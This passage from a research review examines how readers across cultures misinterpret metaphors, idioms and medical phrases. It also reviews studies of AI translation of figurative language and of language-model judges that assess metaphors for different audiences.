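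These low scores probably exaggerate the differences between cultures. The researchers encouraged the writers to emphasise their own culture, and each language had only two or three writers, so one person's fondness for food similes could affect the result for a whole language. The program also counted "seasonal rain" and "rainy season" as different vehicles. Most importantly, nobody measured how often two writers of the same language chose the same vehicles. Most of the variation in Wu and Piper's story morals was between individuals, and the same could be true of vehicles.

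Readers can sometimes understand a metaphor even when its image is unfamiliar. One Sundanese writer described weather in which "you can fry fish on the asphalt", and readers almost anywhere could work out that it was hot. An Indonesian writer compared two sisters' faces to an areca nut split in half, which Indonesians say of people who look alike. But splitting a nut separates the matching halves, so a reader who doesn't know the saying might think that the sisters have quarrelled.

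Kabra and colleagues also used MABL to test models, which had to choose between two meanings for each expression, so guessing would give 50%. A version of GPT-3 was right for 75% of English expressions but only 50% to 64% of those in the seven other languages. Later models have done much better on similar tests.

### English similes in translation

Before collecting new sentences, Kabra and colleagues tried translating an existing English collection with Google Translate. Team members who knew French, Hindi or Japanese each checked 100 sentences. They judged 13% of the French translations, 21% of the Japanese and 40% of the Hindi to be wrong, often because an expression such as a "sharp" conversation has no direct equivalent.

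They also asked whether each expression would make sense to a native speaker from the culture. By this standard, 17% of the expressions were culturally irrelevant in French, 17% in Japanese and 20% in Hindi. With only 100 sentences per language, the differences between these figures mean little. Better translation software would reduce the first kind of error, but even an accurate translation can refer to something its readers don't know or that they see differently.

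An American wrote "it's as classic as pancakes for breakfast" to mean that something was very classic. Most people in Japan don't think of pancakes as a traditional breakfast, so Kabra and colleagues thought "it's not classic" would be a more suitable interpretation there. An accurate word-for-word translation could therefore reverse the meaning.

Kabra and colleagues did not test the sentence on Japanese readers, and some might understand it. From the word "classic", a reader could guess that pancakes are traditional where the writer lives. The reader would then understand the meaning but feel that the writer had a different audience in mind. "That song is pancakes for breakfast" would be harder to understand because the reader would have to work out which quality the song shares with pancakes, and might decide that the song is sweet, heavy or foreign.

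### Students and their lecturers' metaphors

Littlemore (2003), in *The effect of cultural background on metaphor interpretation*, tested how 18 Bangladeshi civil servants understood metaphors used by their lecturers. The participants had good English and were taking a six-week course at the University of Birmingham. Littlemore recorded 15 hours of their lectures and chose seven metaphors that conveyed an opinion. The participants read each one in a short extract, then wrote down what it meant and what the lecturer thought about the subject. An interpretation counted as wrong only if both Littlemore and a second judge considered it wrong.

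| Lecturer's metaphor | What students missed | Students who missed it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| "top-down, bottom-up forms of assessment" | The lecturer's doubts | 16 |
| A cat's colour doesn't matter "as long as it catches mice" | The meaning and the lecturer's opinion | 15 |
| "freeing up external trade" | The lecturer's approval | 7 |
| "trickle down economics" | The lecturer's neutral or negative view | 3 |
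| "the creaking apparatus of public administration" | Nothing | 0 |
| Cutting back "the machinery of Government" | Nothing | 0 |
| Letting the economy "live or die" by competition | Nothing | 0 |

The saying about the cat, which the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping made famous, recommends whatever policy works. Students typically gave answers such as "Government should work properly", which kept the general subject but lost the pragmatism. All 18 students understood from the assessment metaphor that assessment went in two directions. Only two said that the lecturer saw a problem with this arrangement, although the extract later mentioned "a lot of ethical problems". The students later explained that their own organisation had no assessment from below.

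Littlemore thought differences in values might explain the errors. In a questionnaire, the students favoured clear rules and hierarchy more than their lecturers did. Littlemore had chosen four of the metaphors because they seemed to involve attitudes to uncertainty or hierarchy, and these were the four that students misread. The other three concerned values on which the two groups did not differ significantly. Littlemore concluded that students tended to interpret metaphors in ways that supported their own values.

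Seven metaphors are too few to establish this, and the easier extracts also contained clearer clues, as Littlemore acknowledges. The lecturer who described letting the economy "live or die" immediately added "and actually quite a lot of it died", while the saying about the cat came with almost no explanation. Some of the supposed misreadings also seem reasonable. The extract about "freeing up external trade" reads much like a textbook definition, so a student who thought the lecturer was neutral may have judged the words fairly. Giving the same task to British students would have shown how many readers miss these opinions even without a cultural difference.

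### Four kinds of misreading

A reader can fail to interpret an expression at all, take it literally, supply the wrong ground, or understand the ground but get the connotation wrong. The table gives an example of each. Littlemore's students made the mistake in the last row, and the other examples are hypothetical. The dinosaur example comes from *Cultural Bias Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts the metaphor's usual meanings in English and Chinese.

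| Kind of misreading | Expression | Intended meaning | What the reader understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretation | "His friend is Abunuwasi" (from Swahili) | The friend is crafty, like the trickster in East African folk tales | Nothing, because the name is unfamiliar |
| Literal reading | "There were bugs in your urine" | The patient has a urinary infection | There were insects in the sample |
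| Wrong ground | "He is a dinosaur" | He is old-fashioned | He is ugly |
| Wrong connotation | "top-down, bottom-up forms of assessment" | Assessment in two directions, which causes problems | Assessment in two directions, which is fine |

A reader who has never heard of Abunuwasi can look up the name. A literal reading often sounds absurd, which may make the reader suspicious, although the Iranian student in Berkeley took "solution of my problems" to mean a chemical solution and found that it made sense. Errors of ground and connotation are harder to notice because the sentence still makes sense, as with the shark metaphor.

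In *Difficulties in metaphor comprehension faced by international students*, researchers asked non-native English-speaking students at a British university to identify difficult words and phrases in lecture extracts. About 40% of the difficult items made up entirely of familiar words involved metaphor. When students misinterpreted a metaphor, they seemed aware of having difficulty in only about 4% of cases. A writer who relies on readers to ask about anything unclear would therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

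Errors of connotation may be especially harmful in teaching. In *The use of metaphor in university lectures*, Littlemore (2001) found that lecturers used metaphors mainly to evaluate things, and that overseas students tended to focus on inappropriate connotations of the vehicle. A glossary would help with "dinosaur", but it might not have helped the 16 students who missed the lecturer's doubts about assessment, because they could already explain the phrase.

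### Why idioms seem clear to people who know them

Writers are poor judges of whether a metaphor is clear, because they already know what it means. For *Intuitions of the transparency of idioms* (1995), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly taught people English idioms that had fallen out of use, such as "the goose hangs high", which means things are going well. Some participants learned the real meaning and others learned the opposite. Both groups tended to find the meaning they had learned more natural, and they expected someone who had never heard the idiom to interpret it the same way.

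Someone who learns that an idiom about a hanging goose is cheerful might picture a fat goose in the larder before a feast, while someone who learns that it is gloomy might think of the goose's death. Either explanation seems obvious once the reader has a meaning to explain. Keysar and Bly (1999), in *Swimming against the current*, argued that idioms therefore cannot serve as evidence for the habits of thought that Lakoff and Johnson proposed. If an idiom would seem just as sensible with the opposite meaning, its seeming sensible is weak evidence that such a habit produced it.

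Judgements about an idiom's clarity do have some basis, however. Ramonda (2017), in *The role of encyclopedic world knowledge in semantic transparency intuitions of idioms*, asked 15 native English speakers to rate how clearly the literal words of 222 idioms related to their figurative meanings, and to justify some of their ratings. Ramonda concluded that people use general knowledge of the world to make these judgements. An idiom about a ship may be easier to understand for someone who knows how ships work, but a writer can share that knowledge with a colleague and not with a reader on another continent. Carrol, Littlemore and Dowens also found that familiarity affected how transparent an idiom seemed to both native and non-native speakers.

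Language model users can create the same illusion by accident, since many ask for a metaphor and its explanation together. Once they have read that "grief is a tidal pool" refers to small signs of life after a loss, they will find it hard to imagine another reader thinking of stagnation. Reviewers can form their own first impression by reading the metaphor before the explanation, and preferably before the prompt.

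People also may not notice that some of their knowledge is specific to their culture. The annotators for MABL marked which expressions required cultural knowledge. The share ranged from about 6% in Swahili to 24% in Sundanese. English-speaking members of the research team recognised culture-specific terms that the annotators had not marked. Kabra and colleagues suspect that the annotators saw facts about their own culture as common sense.

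Experiments on speech suggest that listeners are overconfident too. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), native Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood their spoken Chinese, even after learning that the Americans didn't know the language. The Americans also overestimated how much they understood. *Language Closeness Exacerbates the Illusion of Understanding* reports that Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, while Mandarin speakers did so more with the dialect. Neither study was about metaphor, but if the pattern extends to it, readers may be most overconfident when the words and images look familiar.

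### Differences within one country

Readers who share a country and a first language can still misunderstand one another's expressions. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair who had no medical or nursing training. They asked what a doctor would mean by various phrases or whether the phrases were good or bad news.

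| Doctor's phrase | Intended meaning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Your chest x-ray was unremarkable" | Good news | 80% |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | Good news | 41% |
| "Bugs in your urine" | A urinary tract infection | 29% |
| "The findings on the x-ray were quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 21% |
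| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

More people connected "occult infection" with a curse than knew it meant a hidden infection. The question format may explain some of the differences, since people answered in their own words for "bugs" and "occult" but chose from a list for most of the others.

Most of these phrases use ordinary words that have a special meaning in medicine, rather than metaphors. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, treats such words separately from technical jargon. They are still relevant to figurative language because people can misunderstand both without noticing. Only 9% of the people at the fair understood "febrile" (feverish), but someone who has never seen the word at least has a reason to ask about it. Someone who hears that an x-ray was "impressive" may mistake this for good news and not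 ask.

Among the volunteers, 65% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 35% of Americans. Yet education predicted understanding for only two of the 13 phrases in the survey. Older people were more likely to understand a "negative" blood culture but less likely to understand "impressive". Gotlieb and colleagues made 39 such comparisons and found seven significant associations, about two of which could be expected by chance. Age and education would therefore be unreliable guides to which phrases a reader understands.

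Confidence was more informative, since people who were surer of their answers were generally more likely to be right. This is more encouraging than the result for international students, but the survey asked people directly how certain they were, and patients are seldom asked this in a consultation.

Understanding can also change over time or differ between countries that share a language. In an earlier British survey, only 52% of 105 adults knew that a "progressing" tumour was bad news. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest that nationality may explain part of the difference, and that more people learned from the COVID-19 pandemic what "positive" and "negative" mean in medical tests.

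Patients now encounter similar language outside the clinic. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, cite a survey in which about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice. They argue that when a chatbot's answer causes harm, no record exists outside the company's platform. They are mainly concerned with inaccurate advice, but the same problem applies to accurate advice that a patient misreads. If someone took a chatbot's metaphor for a growing tumour as good news, their doctor might never find out why they delayed treatment.

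### Age, autism and vocabulary

According to Carrol and colleagues, children's understanding of figurative language usually begins to resemble that of adults at around age 10 or 11. A metaphor that parents enjoy in a bedtime story may therefore mean little to their child.

Researchers have often overgeneralised in describing autistic people as taking figurative language literally. A 2018 meta-analysis by Tamara Kalandadze and colleagues found that autistic participants understood figurative language less well overall than non-autistic participants. However, as *Verbal and Figural Creativity in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* points out, the result depended on how the pooled studies matched the two groups. The gap was large when the groups were matched on age, but they performed similarly when matched on vocabulary and grammar scores.

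Later work supports the importance of general language ability. *Metaphor Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kalandadze, Braeken and colleagues, 2021) concluded that core language skills matter for metaphor in particular. *Online Metaphor Comprehension in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes earlier research in which autistic children and adolescents with normal vocabulary and grammar had no difficulty with figurative language. It also notes that an estimated 25% to 30% of autistic people speak little or not at all, while most metaphor studies involve people with average language skills. The findings may not apply to the people these studies left out.

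New metaphors may still be difficult for autistic readers. *A Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Study of Novel Metaphor and Metonymy Comprehension* (Van Herwegen and Rundblad, 2018) found that autistic participants of all ages understood them less well than non-autistic participants did. Those retested later had improved, so a low score at one age doesn't mean a person will never understand them. A reader's vocabulary is probably a better predictor than an autism diagnosis of whether they will understand a particular metaphor.

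### What may differ when a model writes the metaphor

None of these comprehension experiments used metaphors written by a model, so the results may not transfer directly. Models tend to repeat familiar images, which could make their metaphors easier to understand than a lecturer's improvised ones. But Littlemore's students missed some of their lecturers' opinions even after two weeks with them, and someone reading an unsigned paragraph from a model knows even less about what attitude to expect.

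A chatbot user can ask what a phrase means, which is harder with a leaflet or a recorded lecture. But this helps only readers who realise they may have misunderstood, and the international students rarely did.

In a direct test, researchers would give readers in several countries unlabeled metaphors on the same topics, some written by people and some by models. The readers would explain each metaphor in their own words, say whether it expressed approval or disapproval, and rate their confidence. Researchers could then count the four kinds of misreading separately and check whether readers were confidently wrong more often about the models' metaphors than about people's.

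## Native speakers' ratings of idioms and puns in AI translations

*Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the largest study of AI-translated figurative language. It had native speakers of 15 languages rate how well seven models translated English marketing emails, but did not ask them to explain the models' metaphors, which would have revealed what they had understood. People wrote the original idioms and puns, so the study tests how models handle existing expressions, not which ones they choose.

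### Five emails in 15 languages

Van Doren and colleagues adapted five emails advertising cheese, deodorant, cat-themed mugs, swimwear and a bakery. The original campaigns ran between 2012 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Each model received the same request to translate each email for a particular language and country, such as Swahili in Kenya. For each language, five native speakers living in that country rated every model's translations of the whole emails and of 25 marked phrases. In total, 75 raters gave 13,125 phrase ratings across seven models.

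Raters were told to imagine receiving the email as a customer. A score of 0 meant a serious failure that would leave them confused, disappointed or offended, and 1 meant noticeable errors that didn't hide the main message. A 2 meant slightly odd but usable wording, and a 3 meant nearly perfect wording. Raters could also mark a phrase as left in English.

| Type of phrase | Number of phrases | Examples | Average rating |
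|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 4 | "Valentine's Day", "Labor Day" | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | "cheesemongers", "Swipe right" | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | "icing on the cake", "cat's pajamas" | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | "scent-sational", "shore enough" | 1.45 |

These averages exclude phrases that a model left in English, which happened most often with idioms.

For whole emails, GPT-5 had the highest average rating for overall quality (2.10), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (1.97) and Mistral Medium 3.1 (1.84). These three did not differ significantly in their phrase ratings. Aya Expanse 8B, a much smaller model from Cohere, came last with 1.09, partly because it scored between 0.15 and 0.32 in Urdu, Swahili and Afrikaans, which are not among the 23 languages Cohere designed it for.

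The gap between idioms and cultural concepts depends partly on how the researchers sorted the phrases. They counted "Happy Birthday" as a cultural concept, although most languages have a standard equivalent. They also counted "full throttle" as a cultural concept but "summer comes alive" as an idiom. There were only four idioms, so moving one or two phrases could noticeably change the average. The study also included no human translations, so it can't show how far the models fell short of a professional translator, who might also struggle with some of the puns.

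### From "brie" to "cheese"

The cheese shop's subject line was "Will you brie mine?", a play on the Valentine's Day question "Will you be mine?" The pun depends on "brie" sounding like "be", but in most languages the two words sound nothing alike. Models often produced the equivalent of "be my cheese", which is grammatical but loses both the wordplay and the allusion to Valentine's Day, and might confuse readers.

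The example first appeared in a pilot study with the same main title, *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren and Holland, 2025), which collected 87 evaluations of translations by three unnamed models. Two of the models wrote the Italian for "Do you want to be my cheese?" and the third wrote "Will you be my Brie?", which the Italian reviewer found confusing. The reviewer suggested *Vuoi essere la mia fontina d'ispirazione?*, which works the name of an Italian cheese into a phrase about being a source of inspiration, but admitted that this was probably not the best wordplay.

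Other mistakes reversed the connotation, as with the Danish house that "sails". "The cat's meow" is old American slang for something excellent, but models translated it into German as *Katzenjammer*, literally the wailing of cats, which Germans use for a hangover or a gloomy mood. The reviewer was sure no shop would want the word in an advertisement. A more successful Swedish translation replaced "feline good", a pun on "feeling good", with *spinna av glädje* ("purr with joy"), which drops the pun but keeps the cat and the pleasure.

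Some objections may have reflected personal taste. The Mandarin reviewer disliked *Guanggun Jie* as a translation of "Singles' Day" because *guanggun* is impolite slang for single men. But *Guanggun Jie* is a common Chinese name for the holiday, so other readers might have accepted it. The pilot had only three evaluations of Mandarin translations.

### Why phrases varied more than raters

Five people rated each translation in the main study, so Van Doren and colleagues could separate the difficulty of a phrase from the strictness of a rater. On a log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.76 for phrases and 0.70 for raters. The odds of a translation reaching any given score fall by a factor of about 5.8 (e^1.76) when the phrase is one standard deviation harder than average, and by a factor of about 2 (e^0.70) when the rater is one standard deviation stricter than average. A low rating therefore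 usually had more to do with the phrase than with the rater.

One reason is that some phrases are much easier to translate than others. "Happy Birthday" has a ready equivalent, while "shore enough" works only because "shore" sounds like "sure" in English. But the 1.76 probably also includes differences between models' translations of the same phrase. If it described only the 25 English phrases, the comparison between four puns and 13 cultural concepts would have a standard error of about 1.76 × √(1/4 + 1/13) = 1.0. The published standard error is 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected if the analysis treated all 2,625 translations (25 phrases, seven models and 15 languages) as separate items. If so, the variation arose partly because some models translated a phrase better than others did, and the five raters tended to notice the difference.

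The small standard error makes the results look more general than they are. They are good evidence that these models handled these four idioms and four puns worse than the other phrases, but another four of either could be much easier or harder. The published estimates also include "not translated" as a fifth grade, below "serious failures", although the paper states that the analysis excluded such cases. If the analysis did include them, it penalised models for keeping "Koozies", a brand name for insulated drink sleeves, in English, even though that may sometimes be the best choice.

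Agreement between raters was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was 0.45 overall, 0.40 for idioms and 0.31 for puns. By language, it ranged from 0.27 for Hindi and Mandarin to 0.57 for Dutch. Van Doren and colleagues suggest that interpretations of the translations varied more in the languages with low alphas. But Hindi ranked first of the 15 languages and Mandarin third on Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement. When raters give most items similar scores, the lack of variation can make alpha low even if the raters mostly agree. Hindi's low alpha is therefore weak evidence that Hindi speakers disagreed more than Dutch speakers.

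### Raters who knew the intended meaning

A quality rating doesn't show what a reader understood. A rater who gave a phrase 0 may have been confused or offended, and one who gave it 3 may have misread it as something pleasant.

The raters also knew the intended meaning of each phrase, because they were fluent in English and were instructed to read the original email as well as the translation. As in Keysar and Bly's experiments, this knowledge may have made a phrase seem clearer than it was. A customer in Nairobi who sees only the Swahili version could be more confused than the ratings imply.

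All five researchers list an affiliation with Appen, which sells data annotation, and they recruited the raters through its platform. Appen benefits if companies conclude that they need human evaluation, so an independent replication would be useful. It should be fairly easy because the researchers published their emails, instructions and ratings.

### Metaphors that editors changed in a spy novel

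Editors give more specific evidence than raters because they have to replace the wording they reject. *Metaphors in Literary Post-Editing* (Dorst, Nas and Zeven, 2026) studied how six professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Dutch. The translators had recently graduated from a master's programme at Leiden University and did not know the researchers were interested in metaphor.

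The text was three excerpts from Eddy Shah's spy novel *The Lucy Ghosts*, totalling 798 words and containing 69 metaphors, including everyday ones such as "sources". Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 each translated all three excerpts, and every editor received one excerpt translated by each system.

On average, editors changed 43% of the metaphors, with individual editors changing between 36% and 59%. Dorst and colleagues summarise the result as one in three, which is closer to the minimum than the average. The editors changed 58% of multiword metaphors, such as "get under his skin", and 32% of single-word ones. The few metaphors that all six editors changed were multiword expressions that every system had translated too literally, even though they were common English phrases in their usual form.

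The three systems did about equally well. Editors changed 45% of the metaphors in Google Translate's translations, 42% in GPT-4's and 41% in DeepL's. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was given only a one-sentence prompt, so newer models or more detailed prompts might produce better translations.

An editor's change does not always mean the translation was wrong. One editor replaced a correct Dutch word for "substantial" with a phrase meaning "incredibly successful", while another kept a faulty translation of "breaking cyphers". Dorst and colleagues did not separate necessary changes from optional ones. They also had no human translation for comparison, and an editor would probably change some metaphors in a colleague's translation too.

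In interviews, several editors said that once they had seen the machine's version, they had trouble thinking of the natural Dutch expression and began to doubt their own sense of the language. This could happen to anyone who reviews a model's draft. The editors also said that editing was more work than translating from scratch. *Extending CREAMT* (2025), however, measured editing times and found that professional literary translators worked significantly faster when they edited a language model's translation. Both findings could be true, since editing can take less time and still feel harder.

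### English phrasing in text written directly in other languages

Some literal translation is unsurprising because a translation request contains the English wording, but models can also carry English habits into text they write directly in another language. For idioms, the closest evidence comes from Persian. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task gave the meaning of a Persian idiom and asked for the idiom, and another asked for a Persian equivalent of an English idiom.

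The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was a literal translation or an expression that doesn't exist in Persian. Most of the models often hallucinated when they started from an English idiom, and GPT-4.1 did relatively well overall. In one case, the expected idiom for someone who feels superior to others compares them to a specially spun thread, but a model answered "a mouse in a haystack". This resembles the English "needle in a haystack", but Persian has the needle idiom too, so the mistake may not have come from English.

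There is more evidence about ordinary phrasing than about idioms and puns. Native speakers who tested models for *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, found that English influence was the most prominent problem. Some emails were in correct Polish but began and ended with English stock phrases translated word for word. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar error with a single word. Llama 3.3 used the German *Ladung*, which means a load or an electric charge, to mean a responsibility, as in the English "in charge of". But *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites a study of French and Dutch texts by GPT-4 and two smaller models, in which only 16% of the linguistic errors showed clear English influence.

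The strongest evidence that English has a special effect comes from *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The study compared the probabilities that 39 models gave to natural sentences and to literal copies of another language's phrasing, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. For example, the natural French sentence is *Je joue du violoncelle* ("I play of the cello"), and a copy of the English pattern would be *Je joue le violoncelle*. In languages other than English, models often gave the English-style version a higher probability, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

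Nakai and colleagues also included a kind of control that the Danish idiom study lacked. They compared Japanese phrases that copied English phrasing with ones that copied German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese phrasing. The models preferred natural Japanese less reliably when the alternative copied English, so unfamiliarity with Japanese can't be the whole explanation. The test covered everyday phrases about activities, the body and the senses. Results might differ for idioms, and a model may not write every phrase to which it assigns a high probability.

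Readers may not notice the influence of English on AI-written text. For *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish original German from human translations of English. It classified 60.2% of the texts that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote directly in German as translations, but a native speaker who checked a small sample of Gemini's sentences flagged none. The program relied partly on the frequency of common words such as *auch* ("also"), which a reader is unlikely to count. A literally translated idiom would probably be easier to spot. Valentini and colleagues also point out that these patterns may come from translated texts in the models' training data rather than from the models composing in English first.

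### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both came out in 2025, and no comparable ratings of idioms and puns seem to exist for the strongest models of late 2026. General translation has continued to improve. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in up to 30 languages and found that the gap between languages with a lot of online text and those with little was narrowing with successive releases.

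But their translation test may miss idioms that were translated literally. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and other models compared the result with the original. If a model translates "icing on the cake" word for word in both directions, the English comes back unchanged, even if the version in between makes no sense to a native speaker. Most of the automatic scoring systems tested in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) also failed to penalize this kind of error, and rated literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones.

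Burkert and colleagues also asked models to find grammatical errors in sentences that linguists had chosen for their difficulty. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. In *QFrCoLA* (2025), a test of Quebec French, models did worst at judging sentences with English-influenced wording. A model that writes an English-sounding phrase may therefore miss the mistake when asked to check its own text.

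## Automated checks on generated metaphors

A company that publishes thousands of AI-written texts can't have a person read every metaphor, but it can use a model to look for problems first. Researchers call a model that grades text a judge. No study seems to have tested a complete review of metaphors for readers in different countries. Several studies have tested parts of such a review, though often on analogies, puns or stories instead of metaphors.

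### One sentence through the review

Suppose a model writes an English leaflet for a clinic in Delhi, where most patients speak Hindi at home. One sentence reads, "With her sharp mind, Dr Rao is the owl of our team."

The judge starts by listing the figurative phrases, "sharp mind" and "the owl of our team". It might leave out "sharp mind", because even experts disagree about whether such a familiar phrase is still a metaphor. In *Metaphor identification using large language models*, Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on film reviews that linguists had marked by hand. They measured performance with F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of marked phrases that are correct, recall is the share of real metaphors found, and a perfect F1 is 1. Fine-tuning on hand-marked reviews gave the models a median F1 of 0.79, and most of the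 remaining disagreements involved kinds of phrases already known to be hard to classify.

The judge then identifies the tenor and vehicle of each phrase. In "sharp mind", the tenor is Dr Rao's mind and the vehicle is a blade. In the other phrase, the tenor is Dr Rao and the vehicle is an owl.

The next step is to predict the ground and connotation for a named audience, here Hindi-speaking patients in Delhi. British readers would probably understand that Dr Rao is wise. But the Hindi word for owl, *ullu*, is also a common word for a fool, so some patients may think that the leaflet is mocking her. Others will know the English image of the wise owl, or think of the goddess Laxmi, who rides one. The judge should list several likely readings instead of choosing one. The prompt should also leave out the writing model's explanation, since a judge that has read "owl, meaning wise" may repeat it.

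The judge then compares these readings with the intended meaning and flags any serious mismatch. It passes "sharp mind" but flags "owl," because one plausible reading of "owl" turns praise for a named doctor into an insult.

Finally, the system keeps, explains, replaces or removes each phrase. It keeps "sharp mind". It could explain the other phrase by writing "as wise as an owl", but some patients might still find the comparison odd. It could replace the owl with a lighthouse, but would then have to run the same checks on the new metaphor. Since a clinic leaflet doesn't need a metaphor here, the simplest solution is to remove the phrase and write "Dr Rao has a sharp mind and excellent judgement".

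### Ratings of metaphors

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on models as metaphor raters. The study used 687 human-written metaphors, 469 in Italian and 218 in English, which university students had rated in earlier studies. Three GPT models, given almost the same instructions as the students, rated each metaphor for familiarity, how easily it brought a picture to mind (imageability), and how natural or suitable it seemed (comprehensibility). The table shows the correlation between the models' ratings and the students', where 1 means they ranked the metaphors in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

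| Rating | Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | English | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Familiarity | English | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity | Italian | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Imageability | English | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Imageability | Italian | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were less accurate for metaphors based on physical qualities, such as "some singers are nightingales" (a correlation of 0.60), than for psychological ones, such as "parents are shields" (0.77). Each group contained only 62 metaphors, so the gap could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.08 by a standard calculation). The models also made larger errors on vivid metaphors. The average error grew by about a third of a point for each extra point students gave a metaphor for imageability on a seven-point scale.

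Mangiaterra and colleagues suspect that the models lack the bodily experience that people use to understand such metaphors. They also found that the models rated familiar metaphors lower than people did, as if anything figurative were slightly unusual. In a review, these low ratings would cause false alarms about ordinary phrases such as "sharp mind".

Still, the better models' familiarity ratings were almost as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people judged whether a metaphor made sense. This is encouraging for a company that wants to find obscure metaphors. It is less relevant to the owl, which is familiar and easy to picture, because the study did not measure connotation. The students were also native speakers of the metaphors' language, so the results don't show whether a model can predict the reactions of readers elsewhere.

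*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) provides some evidence on connotation. It collected metaphors for AI from people who also explained what they meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 rated how warm and how positive each metaphor was, and their ratings of 100 metaphors agreed well with those of a psychology student. But the models had access to the writers' explanations, which a patient reading a metaphor in a clinic's leaflet would not have.

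### Scores and rankings

*Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) splits the writing of educational analogies into four stages. To explain the atom, for example, a model finds a familiar comparison (the solar system), matches the parts (nucleus and sun, electrons and planets), writes an explanation and passes it to a judge. When models received the matched parts, the average similarity between their explanations and human-written ones rose from 0.72 to 0.83. Some of this gain is to be expected because the human explanations mention the same parts.

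The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored analogies from 1 to 3 on coherence, how well their parts matched and how much they helped a learner. Seven graduate students scored 45 of the analogies on the same criteria. The average correlation between Claude and a student was 0.37 for coherence, 0.34 for matching and 0.51 for helpfulness. The students didn't agree closely with one another either, with alphas of 0.34 to 0.38.

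Claude did better at ranking three analogies for the same concept. Its rankings correlated significantly with those of six of the seven students (0.31 to 0.71). This suggests having a judge choose among several versions of a sentence instead of scoring one, although the best of three may still be unsuitable. The analogies were in English and the students came from a single institution, so the study did not test cultural fit.

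*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.66, between another judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and raters in the United States. It compared the judge with the average of 15 raters, which smooths out disagreements. A judge that predicts the average American rating well may still miss a reading that only a minority share, and that reading may be the important one in a review for Delhi.

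### Judges that saw puns in literal translations

Judges can also credit a text with figurative meaning it has lost. *Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) studied French translations of English puns such as "A skier retired because he was going downhill". A professional translator wrote that the skier *n'arrivait pas à remonter la pente*, which means both that he couldn't get back up the slope and that he couldn't recover from his troubles. A literal translation usually loses the second meaning.

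Trained native speakers found wordplay in 44% of one set of machine translations, while GPT-5.1 reported it in 64% and Gemini 3 Flash in 83%. The models recognised about nine in ten of the translations that contained wordplay, but GPT-5.1 also reported it in 45% of those without any, and Gemini in 75%. In another set, of only literal translations, people found wordplay in 37%, GPT-5.1 in 74% and Gemini in 86%.

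Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the models may have assumed that an English pun would survive translation. This is hard to reconcile with the wordplay prompt, which contained only the French text. The models may have responded to the form of a joke, since a sentence that begins "Old photographers never die" still looks like a joke when the pun is lost in translation.

A judge may also accept any premise in the question, as GPT-4o mini did with false meanings for Danish idioms. When asked to explain the pun in "I think my learning curve has turned into a circle", Gemini did so, but it also gave an explanation when asked why the same sentence was not a pun. A reviewer who asks "Why might this metaphor offend readers in Delhi?" may therefore get a convincing answer about a harmless metaphor. It is probably safer to ask a neutral question, such as what those readers might understand by the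 metaphor.

The study's most accurate method used lists of words instead of a judge. Native speakers marked the words that carried the double meaning in human translations of each pun, and a program checked whether a new translation contained any of them. Across 12 sets of translations, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with human judgements. Nine of the sets were mixtures of the same professional and literal translations, which made a high correlation easier to achieve. A similar list for metaphors could still be useful. If Hindi speakers had added "owl: may mean fool" to it, a simple search would have found the problem in the leaflet.

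### Cultural errors that judges miss

*JuICE* (2026) tested whether judges could find cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. The texts were for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and 44 native speakers helped to identify the errors. One story used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where it reminds many people of funerals and ceremonies. Metaphors can have the same kind of error in connotation, though the benchmark was not designed to test them.

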